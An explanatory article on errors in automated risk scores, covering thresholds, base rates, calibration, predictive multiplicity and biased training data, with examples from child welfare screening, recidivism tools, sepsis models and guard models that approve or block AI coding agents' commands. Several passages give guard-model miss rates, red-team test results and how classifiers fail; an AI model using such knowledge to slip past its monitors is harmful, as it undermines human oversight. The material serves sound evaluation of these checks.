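# Errors in automated risk scores, and independent scorers and human review as checks on them

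## How a risk score becomes a decision

An automated risk score is a number that a computer system gives a case to indicate how likely or how serious a harm is. Banks score loan applicants, courts score defendants and hospitals score patients. More recently, developers of AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task by issuing commands to a computer) have begun to assess commands for risk before they run. To act on a score, someone must choose a threshold, the score at or above which the organisation flags, blocks or investigates a case. A wrong score does harm when it puts a case on the wrong side of that threshold. The three main kinds of proposal for catching wrong scores are to add a second scorer that judges the same case independently, to have people and models review each other's judgements, and to repair the first scorer and limit what it may decide. How much any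 of these can help depends on how the score leads to an action. A child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania and a program that checks a coding agent's commands illustrate the process from score to action.

### From a hotline call to an investigation

Child protection agencies in the United States receive more than 3.6 million referrals (reports of suspected abuse or neglect) a year, according to *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making* by Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues. The worker who takes a call can hardly make systematic use of the past records of every child and adult named in it. Allegheny County has used a model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to do part of that work since August 2016.

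According to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), the tool's builders fitted a model to nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, using 800 items of administrative data that were available when each call came in, such as earlier referrals. The model estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. When a new call arrives, the screener checks the names against the county's data warehouse and runs the tool, which returns a score from 1 to 20.

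County policy then ties some scores to a default decision. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of the score, and the software defaults to an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are seven or older, it defaults to no investigation. For other calls, the screener sees the number and there is no default. Supervisors can override either default and often do. *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County DHS, 2019) reports that staff agreed with 61% of automatic "screen-in" flags between December 2016 and November 2018. The score plays no part after screening, because the investigator who visits the family never sees it. It also does not affect the more serious class of reports, which the county must investigate regardless, as Allegheny County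 DHS (2024) explains in its overview of a later evaluation.

Partnership on AI's *Tools must not conflate multiple distinct predictions* argues that a risk tool should predict one specific outcome, because nobody can interpret a high score that blends several. Allegheny's first version predicted new referrals as well as removals. The county dropped the new referrals because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool now predicts only removal, which is a court's decision, although Allegheny County DHS's current public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". In the hotline's statistics, a "harmful case" therefore means a referral that is followed by a removal.

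### From a command to a block

A guard model classifies the inputs, outputs or actions of another AI system as safe or unsafe. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users to approve commands and file changes one by one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a guard model decides whether to approve them instead. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

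The agent can read and search files, and edit those inside the project folder, without approval. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine go to the guard model. The guard model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot influence its decision. A fast first stage decides whether to block the action and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it decides to block, a second stage reasons in writing about the same material before giving a verdict. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

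OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions at the sandbox's edge. Vaughan (2026) reports in a personal blog post, *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*, that this reviewer returns a risk score, a risk level and a rationale. In *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI describes the aim as letting everyday low-risk actions proceed without interruption while stopping riskier ones for review.

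All of these systems approximate one formula, which Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023) give in *The Misuse of AUC*. A score function r turns the recorded features x of a case into a number, and the decision is "yes" when r(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold, and "no" otherwise. Claude Code's first stage outputs only the yes or no, so its instruction to err towards blocking has the same effect as a low threshold.

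### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Suppose a scorer evaluates 100,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 90% of the harmful cases and 1% of the harmless ones. Each case is either harmful or harmless, and either flagged or not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Harmful (100) | Harmless (99,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (1,089) | Correct flags (true positives): 90 | False alarms (false positives): 999 |
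| Not flagged (98,911) | Misses (false negatives): 10 | Correct passes (true negatives): 98,901 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the scorer fails to flag, here 10 in 100. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 1%. Each rate is calculated from one column of the table. A person who has just received a flag wants to know what share of flags are right. That share is calculated from the top row and is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

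That figure depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, which is one in a thousand in the example. If one case in eight were harmful, roughly the removal rate in a sample on which developers tested the Allegheny tool, the same scorer with the same two error rates would make 11,250 correct flags and 875 false ones. About 93% of its flags would then be right.

The share of flags that are correct can be low in practice. *The Number that Knocks* (17sog, 2026), a Substack series and so a weak source, cites a 2017 Los Angeles County report on an abandoned pilot called Project AURA. The pilot correctly identified 171 cases at the highest risk and raised 3,829 false alarms, so by those counts about 4% of its flags were right. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate this share for Claude Code, because the company measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary commands and misses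 on a separate collection of dangerous ones. Together, the two sets don't show how often dangerous commands occur in real use.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of a scorer when harm is rare. The scorer in the table gets 1,009 cases wrong, while a rule that flags nothing would get only 100 wrong, even though it would miss every harmful case.

### What a threshold trades away

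Lowering the threshold for acting on a risk score catches more harmful cases but raises more false alarms. For example, *SkillGate* (2026) is a guard that looks for malicious code in "skill" files, which add instructions and tools to a coding agent. In a test on 1,500 harmless files, it rated 17 at medium severity or above, and only about 3 of those at high. With the same ratings, a policy that blocks at "high" therefore stops far fewer legitimate files than one that acts at "medium", but it also lets through any malicious file rated medium.

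Claude Code's second stage involves a similar trade-off. Anthropic reports that it cuts the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises the miss rate on real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 actions. If about nine of the 52 were missed with the second stage, the true miss rate could plausibly be between roughly 9% and 30%.

A better scorer can reduce both errors at once, which moving a threshold cannot do. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) added examples and counterexamples to the written rules that guard models apply. One model's detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of 252 harmless actions it needlessly interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. The test cases were synthetic and Beno works for a company in this business, so the size of the gain deserves some caution.

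Setting a threshold is a different task from estimating risk. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, treat estimating risk as purely statistical, while acting on the estimate depends on how people value the outcomes. Any threshold implies a view of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody has stated it. The US Department of Justice has repeatedly changed the thresholds of PATTERN, its tool for predicting reoffending by federal prisoners, partly to reduce racial disparities. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues reasonably take these changes as evidence that the thresholds are policy choices.

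### Ranking and calibration

Developers often defend a risk tool with a single figure, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. One version of the Allegheny tool had an AUC of 0.76, so a child whom a court later removed scored higher than a child who stayed at home about three times in four.

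That gives little information about what happens at a score of 18. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues show why with two scorers that each rank ten cases, five harmful (+) and five harmless (−). Each scorer flags the cases to the right of the slash, which marks the threshold.

| Scorer | Cases from lowest score to highest | AUC | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | − − − + + / − − + + + | 0.84 | 6 of 10 |
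| B | + − − − − / + + + + − | 0.64 | 8 of 10 |

Scorer A ranks cases better than Scorer B but makes more wrong decisions, because its ordering mistakes are all around the middle, where the threshold happens to fall. Scorer B puts one harmful case at the very bottom and one harmless case at the very top. These two mistakes make its ranking much worse, but each causes only one wrong decision. Choosing the best threshold for each scorer does not always solve the problem. In another pair from the same paper, the scorer with an AUC of 0.88 gets 8 out of 10 decisions right, while the one with an AUC of 0.84 gets 9.

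The AUC also doesn't measure the size of the scores. Halving every score preserves their order, so the AUC stays the same. But if the threshold doesn't change, every case that used to score between the threshold and twice the threshold is no longer flagged.

Calibration is the agreement between a scorer's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a scorer is well calibrated, 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 prove harmful. Researchers often summarize the gap between stated and observed rates in one figure, the expected calibration error. Allegheny's scores of 1 to 20 are not probabilities, so checking calibration there would mean comparing the model's underlying estimates with the removals that followed.

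A scorer can be well calibrated without ranking cases well, and vice versa, as Petersen and colleagues show with two extreme examples. A scorer that gives every case the base rate (0.001 in the example of 100,000 cases) is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish one case from another. A scorer that gives every harmless case a number just below 0.5 and every harmful case a number just above it ranks them perfectly but has poor calibration. With a threshold of 0.5, it would never make a wrong decision. Good calibration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good decisions at a given threshold, though it matters a great deal once a person reads the score as a probability.

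### What people mean by a check

The word "check" covers three arrangements with different purposes. One is a second scorer on each case. For the proposals, a scorer is independent if it judges the case without seeing the first verdict. Researchers have to measure whether its mistakes are also independent. The second stage in Claude Code falls short of independence. Its prompt differs from the first stage's only in the final instruction, and it runs only on commands that the first stage has flagged, so it can reverse a wrong block but can't catch a command that the first stage wrongly allowed.

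In another arrangement, a person reviews each case, such as the Allegheny supervisor who overrides a default or the programmer who approves a command. The reviewer may know things that the records lack, including what the caller said. But reviewers may also accept the machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. Partnership on AI notes that they may also ignore the output altogether.

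Outside validation tests a scorer as a whole and does not re-decide individual cases. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), the Stanford researchers Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince asked whether more of the children whom Allegheny investigated went on to receive further action, and whether more of those it screened out went two months without a new referral. For Claude Code, the safety company Apollo Research supplied synthetic attacks, Anthropic strengthened the guard model against them, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Such work can show how often a scorer fails, but a screener cannot use it to tell whether the score for a particular call is wrong.

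### Three ways a score goes wrong

When a score is close to the threshold, a trivial change in the input can reverse the decision. A scorer fitted to past cases depends on the data recorded in those cases, and it can fail when new cases differ. A scorer's confidence level can also be higher than its share of correct decisions justifies.

These faults can occur together. *Parallax* (2026), a security design for AI agents, includes a classifier for prompt injection, which means hostile instructions planted in text that a model reads. When its designers ran the classifier on every type of action, it blocked 14 of 50 legitimate actions, labelling them as injections with a confidence of 1.00. The classifier had been trained on passages of injected text, which look quite different from agents' commands.

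## Errors near the threshold

If an agency scored a case again with a slightly different model, or after a clerk corrected one entry in the records, the score would change a little. Most decisions would stay the same, but the decision could reverse in a case whose score is very close to the threshold.

### How often a decision flips

Suppose each score is an underlying value plus random noise, and the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with standard deviation s. Let d be the distance between the underlying value and the threshold. The decision flips when the noise carries the score across the threshold, and the probability of that is

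P(flip) = Φ(−d/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table gives the results for a threshold of 0.50 and s = 0.05.

| Underlying value | Distance in standard deviations | Chance that the decision flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.4 | 34% |
| 0.55 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.60 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.70 | 4 | 0.003% |

A case with a true score of exactly 0.50 is equally likely to be scored above or below the threshold. If cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the noise reverses about 4% of all decisions. Roughly four-fifths of those reversals are for cases between 0.45 and 0.55, which make up only a tenth of the total.

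The formula needs a value for s, and developers can easily set it too low. A model's confidence interval usually reflects the limited size of its sample but not the choices made in building the model. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* compares six models of heart disease risk on patients in English primary care. For women whose ten-year risk was 3–4% under one model, QRISK2, the average 95% confidence interval ran from 3.3% to 3.6%. Under another model, the middle 95% of the same women had risks from 1.5% to 6.1%. For women at 9–10% under QRISK2, the middle 95% ranged from 4.4% to 16.5% under that other model. If doctors offered treatment at 10%, none of these women would qualify under QRISK2, but some would under the other model.

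Comparing decisions at a single threshold can hide this instability. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes two classifiers that make the same yes-or-no decisions at one threshold, although one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. At a threshold of 20%, that person's outcome would depend on which classifier the organisation used.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

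Predictive multiplicity occurs when a prediction problem allows several models of similar accuracy that give conflicting predictions for the same people. The models that perform almost as well as the best one form a Rashomon set, named after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Multiplicity is possible whenever models make mistakes. Two models that each get a yes-or-no question wrong in 10% of cases are equally accurate. Their predictions never differ if they are wrong about the same cases, but differ in 20% of cases if their errors don't overlap.

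Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how much similarly accurate risk models disagree. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. They used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 alternative scoring rules with nearly the same error on the training data, then applied all 78 to 1,881 people released in 2019. Two rules picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time. The rules gave conflicting predictions for about 560 people, roughly 30% of the total, and the same prediction for everyone else. Within that smaller group, two random rules disagreed about a given person roughly 30% of the time. Most of these people had scores close to the threshold.

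Singh and Castillo derive a limit on how much models with a given error rate can disagree. In a large pool of models that are each wrong for 30% of people, a random pair can disagree at most 42% of the time. Their own models stayed well below the limit because they tended to make the same mistakes, even though they gave quite different weights to a prisoner's characteristics. The low disagreement may be partly because every model had to give higher scores for worse indicators and have similar error rates across demographic groups, which left fewer ways to disagree.

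Other work reports more disagreement. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined data on COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Switching from the best model to one only 1% less accurate changed the predictions for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected 44%. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the same data and found conflicting predictions for about 52% of people across more than two million simple decision trees. The 52% figure sounds worse than it is, because a person counts as affected if even one tree gives a different prediction, so adding models can raise the figure but not lower it.

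Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore also propose a conflict ratio for each person, the share of models that give the less common verdict. It runs from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. If the models' scores varied as in the table above, someone with an underlying value of 0.52 would have a conflict ratio of about 0.34. An organisation can estimate the ratio by training a few hundred alternative models, provided it varies the training data as well as the settings. In an artificial test where half the cases had a 50% chance of either outcome, models trained on identical data mostly agreed even on those cases. Training on random resamples of the data revealed most of the conflict.

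Models can disagree because of chance alone. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of several medical imaging systems, changing only the random starting values in the last layer. The copies disagreed on 1.2% of the samples in one set of blood cell images and on 50% in a set of breast ultrasounds. With two exceptions, there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy among a system's copies. Copies generally disagreed more where accuracy was lower, as one would expect, since models that make more mistakes can differ on more cases.

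### Why calibration does not stabilise decisions

Two well-calibrated models can disagree about who is above the threshold. Suppose a bank has 200 borderline applicants, of whom 100 will default, and refuses anyone whose risk is at least 0.50. Model 1 sorts them by income and Model 2 by years in their current job. Each model gives a risk of 0.48 to the better half on its measure and 0.52 to the worse half. Together, the two models divide the applicants into four groups of 50, and the table shows how many people in each group default.

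| | Longer in job (Model 2: 0.48) | Shorter in job (Model 2: 0.52) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income (Model 1: 0.48) | 23 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Lower income (Model 1: 0.52) | 25 of 50 | 27 of 50 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. Of the 100 people to whom Model 1 gives a score of 0.48, exactly 48 default, and the same is true of Model 2. Yet the models lead to opposite decisions about 100 of the 200 applicants.

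Cavus (2026) argues in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* that calibration describes averages over many cases, whereas a decision depends on which side of a threshold a single case falls on. To test this, he trained up to 20 models of different types on each of nine credit datasets and kept those whose AUC, a measure of ranking quality, was within 5% of the best. He then counted how often the others disagreed with the best model about each applicant. When the models' average confidence in their verdicts was above 0.90, they hardly ever disagreed. Near the threshold of 0.5, disagreement rose to between 50% and 80%.

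Cavus next recalibrated the models by fitting a correction that brings predicted probabilities closer to observed frequencies. This reduced disagreement in five datasets where the original probabilities were poorly calibrated. Across his data, average disagreement about applicants with the rarer outcome fell from 13.8% to between 8.4% and 9.8%, depending on the method. But in two small datasets of about 1,000 and 1,300 applicants, where the models were already well calibrated, recalibration increased both calibration error and disagreement. Cavus's explanation is that the correction was fitted to only 200 to 264 cases, so it partly followed random variation and moved borderline applicants across the threshold.

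His claim that calibration cannot guarantee stable decisions follows from logic, as the bank example shows. The evidence that recalibrating a good model makes it worse is weaker, because it comes from two small datasets and one software package for building models. Results from the other datasets suggest that recalibration is worth doing when a model's probabilities are clearly wrong and there are enough cases to fit the correction.

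### Where the threshold should be

So far the threshold has been a given. A short derivation shows how to set it from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, c_miss the cost of a miss and c_FA the cost of a false alarm. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the case is a mistake only if it is harmless, and passing it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected costs are:

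- flag: (1 − p) × c_FA
- do not flag: p × c_miss

Flagging is at least as good when (1 − p) × c_FA ≤ p × c_miss. Rearranging gives the rule: flag when

p ≥ c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss).

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.50. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05, so the organisation should flag even cases with a 95% chance of being harmless.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply a fuller version of the rule to a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They set the harm of a missed cancer at 95, because they estimate that 95% of such patients die or suffer severe harm, and the harm of a false alarm, which leads to unneeded surgery, at 5. Those two numbers alone would give a threshold of 5/(5 + 95), or 5%. But about 15% of patients whose cancer is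 correctly flagged also die or suffer severe harm, so a correct flag reduces the harm by 80 rather than 95. This raises the threshold to 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

The number of mistakes is a poor guide to the harm they do. In the data Wynants and colleagues use, 41% of tumours were cancerous, and the threshold with the fewest mistakes is 31%. In 1,000 such patients, it would give about 49 misses and 89 false alarms. The 6% threshold would give about 8 misses and 230 false alarms, 100 more mistakes in total. But if each miss counts as 80 units of harm and each false alarm as 5, the 6% threshold reduces the total harm from about 4,400 to about 1,800.

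### Why borderline errors are cheap on average

The rule has a reassuring consequence. At the threshold, flagging and not flagging have the same expected cost, because that is how the rule chooses the threshold. Away from it, the expected extra cost of taking the worse option is

(c_FA + c_miss) × (distance of p from the threshold).

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 19. For a case with a risk of 0.05, flagging and passing both have an expected harm of 0.95. At 0.06, flagging has an expected harm of 0.94 and passing 1.14, a difference of 0.20. At 0.50, the figures are 0.50 and 9.50, a difference of 9.00, so the wrong decision there adds 45 times as much expected harm as it does at 0.06.

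Noise therefore flips decisions most often where a flip does the least harm. In the example with a threshold of 0.50, where the two kinds of error are equally harmful, a case at 0.52 flips 34% of the time. But that case already had a 48% chance of being harmless, so a flip raises the chance of a wrong decision only from 48% to 52%. Over 100 such cases, noise adds between one and two mistakes. Much of the error near the threshold would remain even if the score had no noise.

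An error near the threshold adds little expected harm, given what is known when the decision is made. But a child who comes to harm after a hotline screens out the call suffers just as much whether the score was one point below the threshold or ten.

The argument also requires that the score be calibrated near the threshold and that the losses assigned to each kind of error be right. If cases scored at 0.05 prove harmful 30% of the time, the average loss is 5.7 from passing one and 0.7 from flagging it, so passing it is a serious mistake even though the choice looks like a toss-up. Confident errors, in which a harmful case gets a very low score, cause large losses for the same reason. Wynants and colleagues point out that reliable figures for the losses are rarely available and may not carry over to another place or time. They suggest that a more risk-averse person might set the cancer threshold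 at 1% instead of 6%. A patient at 5% would then be a clear case for surgery, although she would be sent home under the 6% threshold.

The total harm from borderline errors also depends on how many unclear cases a system handles, and an average error rate from one kind of work may be a poor guide to the rate in another. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a deployed permission classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a far higher miss rate than its developer had reported from a different workload.

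### The objection from arbitrary treatment

Averaging the harm from errors hides who suffers it. For a prison service, holding or releasing a prisoner exactly at the threshold is equally good on average, but the prisoner bears all the harm of a false alarm, since a high score may keep him in prison longer. The only difference between him and a similar prisoner who goes home may be the choice of one scoring rule from 78. Lockfisch and colleagues raise the same objection for patients, whose diagnosis may depend on which model a hospital picked rather than on anything in their scans. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) adds that such decisions are hard to justify on substantive grounds. An official could show the prisoner his score, but a complete explanation would have to mention that an equally accurate rule would have scored him lower.

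Frohnapfel and colleagues base a legal argument on this. The European Union's AI Act calls for providers of high-risk systems to give information about the systems' accuracy for specific persons as well as overall. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that if equally good models split evenly in their predictions about someone, none of them can make a reliable prediction about that person, however accurate they are on average. They want providers to give users a way to check the conflict ratio for each individual, and they want users to involve a human when the ratio is high. They acknowledge that the second recommendation goes beyond the Act.

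One reply is that every threshold treats nearly identical people differently. A child welfare agency that can investigate only some families will leave out a family just below the threshold, whichever model it uses. The complaint must therefore be that the organisation had no good reason to prefer the model that decided the case, not just that similar people got different results. Lockfisch and colleagues accept that using the single best model would not be arbitrary, since better performance is a reason to choose it, but they argue that tests often cannot identify a best model.

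Even then, a person may not have been wronged if the organisation chose a model in good faith and applied it to everyone. The objection is stronger when someone can choose the model to get a particular outcome. Cavus warns that a lender could pick whichever model or calibration method refuses a given applicant and still pass any audit of average performance. Fixing the model before seeing the cases would remove much of that danger, although the choice would still be arbitrary for people near the threshold. Variety between organisations also has some value, because if every lender used the same model, the same borderline applicant would be turned down everywhere.

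Singh and Castillo propose to settle doubtful cases in the prisoner's favour by giving each person the lowest score that any of the 78 rules produces. On the 2019 releases, this reduced the false alarm rate from 43% with an ordinary version of their model to 28%, but raised the miss rate from 17% to 31%. RisCanvi itself missed 84%. The average of the two error rates barely changed, so the policy worked much as a higher threshold would have. Under the cost rule, this means treating false alarms as more serious than before. That may be right for punitive decisions, where the law already tends to give the accused the benefit of the doubt, and Singh and Castillo limit their case to these. The policy is harder to apply to a child welfare hotline, where sparing parents needless investigations would mean missing more children at risk.

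## Scores fitted to past cases

If all 78 Catalan scoring rules put a prisoner far below the threshold, his score would be stable. It could still be wrong, because Singh and Castillo built every rule from the same prison records.

Strictly, a model overfits when it fits chance patterns in the data used to build it, though people often use "overfitting" for any failure on new cases. A model can also fail because the new cases are different, because the outcomes of some old cases are unknown, because past treatment made a danger look small, or because earlier scores changed what the records contain. More records of the same kind would help with overfitting but not with the other four problems.

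### Five different faults

Small samples contain many chance patterns. Suppose a hospital has treated eight patients with a rare condition and none of them died. A flexible model may then give the condition a risk of death close to zero. If the true risk is 20%, all eight patients would survive about one time in six (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), so a model that covers dozens of rare conditions will probably underestimate the risk of some of them by chance. With 800 patients, it would be practically impossible for none to die. Cavus's recalibration on 200 to 264 loan applicants seems to have fitted chance patterns in the same way.

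Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a scorer was built on and the cases it now scores. It can occur even when the patterns in the old cases were real. The software company Epic sells American hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

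A third fault, selective labels, arises when an organisation learns the outcomes of only the cases it chose to investigate. Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 calls about families with an earlier referral and 1,000 about families without one, and 10% of the calls in each group involve abuse. Screeners pick 800 calls from the first group and 200 from the second, at random within each group, and investigators find 80 and 20 cases of abuse. A model that counts every uninvestigated call as harmless will estimate the risk at 8% for the first group and 2% for the second, although the true risks are equal. This may be one reason caseworkers complain that scores give too much weight to a family's history. Fitting the model only to investigated calls would solve the problem here, but not if screeners also chose calls for reasons not in the records, such as how frightened the caller sounded.

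Treatment can also make dangerous conditions look safe. Doctors consider blood sodium healthy at 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre. Yet in one hospital's intensive care records, patients with levels above 155 had a lower risk of death than patients at 145, after adjustment for other risk factors. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) attribute this to aggressive treatment of the most extreme cases.

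Finally, a score can change the data that developers later use to train or test it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so the patient can count as a sepsis case partly because of the alert. The alert then looks correct, and the next version of the model may train on that record. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, which is mildly reassuring. But all four health systems had already been using an older version for alerts, so comparing sepsis rates before and after the change would miss any effect that both versions had.

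### How asthma came to look protective

The best-known case of hidden risk comes from patients with pneumonia. Lengerich and colleagues analysed records from 78 American hospitals, dated July 1987 to December 1988. After adjustment for the other recorded risk factors, the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease, and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. The results did not depend on the type of model.

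Lengerich and colleagues suggest that doctors often treat patients with chronic conditions more aggressively, which is a more plausible explanation than the literal reading, that a damaged lung helps a patient survive pneumonia. These patients may also regard their symptoms as more urgent, so some would reach hospital earlier. The records show the risk that remained after earlier or more aggressive treatment, but a doctor deciding on treatment needs to know the risk without it.

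An example with invented risks shows how this can lead to a bad decision. Suppose pneumonia patients without asthma have a 10% risk of death with ordinary care. Their odds of death are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. Odds 20% lower are 0.089, or a risk of about 8.2%. Suppose also that patients with asthma would have a 15% risk with ordinary care, but hospitals have always given them intensive care, which lowers the risk to 8.2%, so the records show only the lower figure for them.

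A hospital now fits a model to these records and gives intensive care to anyone with a score of 9% or more. A typical patient without asthma scores 10% and gets intensive care, while a typical patient with asthma scores 8.2% and gets ordinary care. The model predicts 82 deaths per 1,000 patients with asthma, but 150 per 1,000 die under ordinary care.

The model's predictions were accurate while doctors treated patients as they always had, but became wrong once the hospital used them to choose treatment. Records of a million more patients from the same hospitals would only make the 8.2% estimate more precise. To estimate the 15%, the hospital would need cases in which patients with asthma received ordinary care, along with enough information about why their doctors chose it.

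### Two tests for traces of past treatment

Researchers can sometimes detect the effects of past treatment without knowing who received which treatment. A patient's underlying risk usually changes smoothly as a blood measurement rises. If doctors start treatment at a round number, the observed risk may drop suddenly there. If they treat more and more patients as the measurement rises, the observed risk may climb, peak and then fall. Lengerich and colleagues devised a test for each pattern.

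Both tests start from a model that adds up a separate curve for each risk factor:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here x₁ might be the patient's blood pressure and f₁ its contribution to the risk. The fitting method builds each curve from small steps, so it can represent a sudden jump that a smoother method would blur.

To test for a jump at one step, the researchers replace the curve around that step with a straight line. They then calculate

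T = ℓ(stepped curve) − ℓ(straightened curve),

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the deaths and survivals that actually occurred. If T is close to zero, a smooth slope explains the outcomes about as well as a jump. A large positive T is evidence of a real jump. In the pneumonia data, for example, the risk of death rises abruptly when systolic blood pressure falls below 80.

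The test for a change of direction uses only the sign of the slope at each step. If a curve passes through risks of 10%, 14%, 19%, 16% and 11%, the signs are +, +, −, −. A standard algorithm for detecting changes in a sequence looks for the point where the signs switch. The researchers consider only peaks, since a valley is usually the healthy range, with higher risk on both sides. For both tests they refit the model to 100 random resamples of the patients, which shows how far a result depends on chance. They warn that some apparent jumps may come from sparse data, and wide variation between resamples helps to identify these.

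In a more recent set of intensive care records, the second pattern appears for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The risk of death is highest at moderately raised levels, between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre, and falls sharply above that. These records include treatments, and use of continuous kidney replacement therapy rises steeply at 3 and again at 6. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because doctors may change several things at once for their sickest patients.

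Neither test could have detected the asthma problem, because asthma is a yes-or-no entry in the records and has no curve in which to find a jump or a peak. Someone who knows medicine has to look at the model and notice that the effect of asthma goes the wrong way, which is only possible if the model is simple enough to inspect.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company had built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

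*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the AUC was only 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, so in 100 stays about seven patients would have sepsis, and the model would raise just under 20 alerts, of which two or three would be correct. These figures imply that it missed about two-thirds of the cases.

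Distribution shift may explain part of the difference between the claimed and measured figures, since Michigan was a new site and the stays were more recent. Another cause is that the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset by when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the one in federal quality measures and removed scores that came after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. A model fitted to Epic's definition estimates when a doctor will recognise sepsis, but the hospital most needs help with the cases that doctors overlook.

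Later evaluations mostly confirmed the poor result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65. But results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

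Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues evaluated it on about 227,000 patient encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. The new version outperformed the old one at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. By August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

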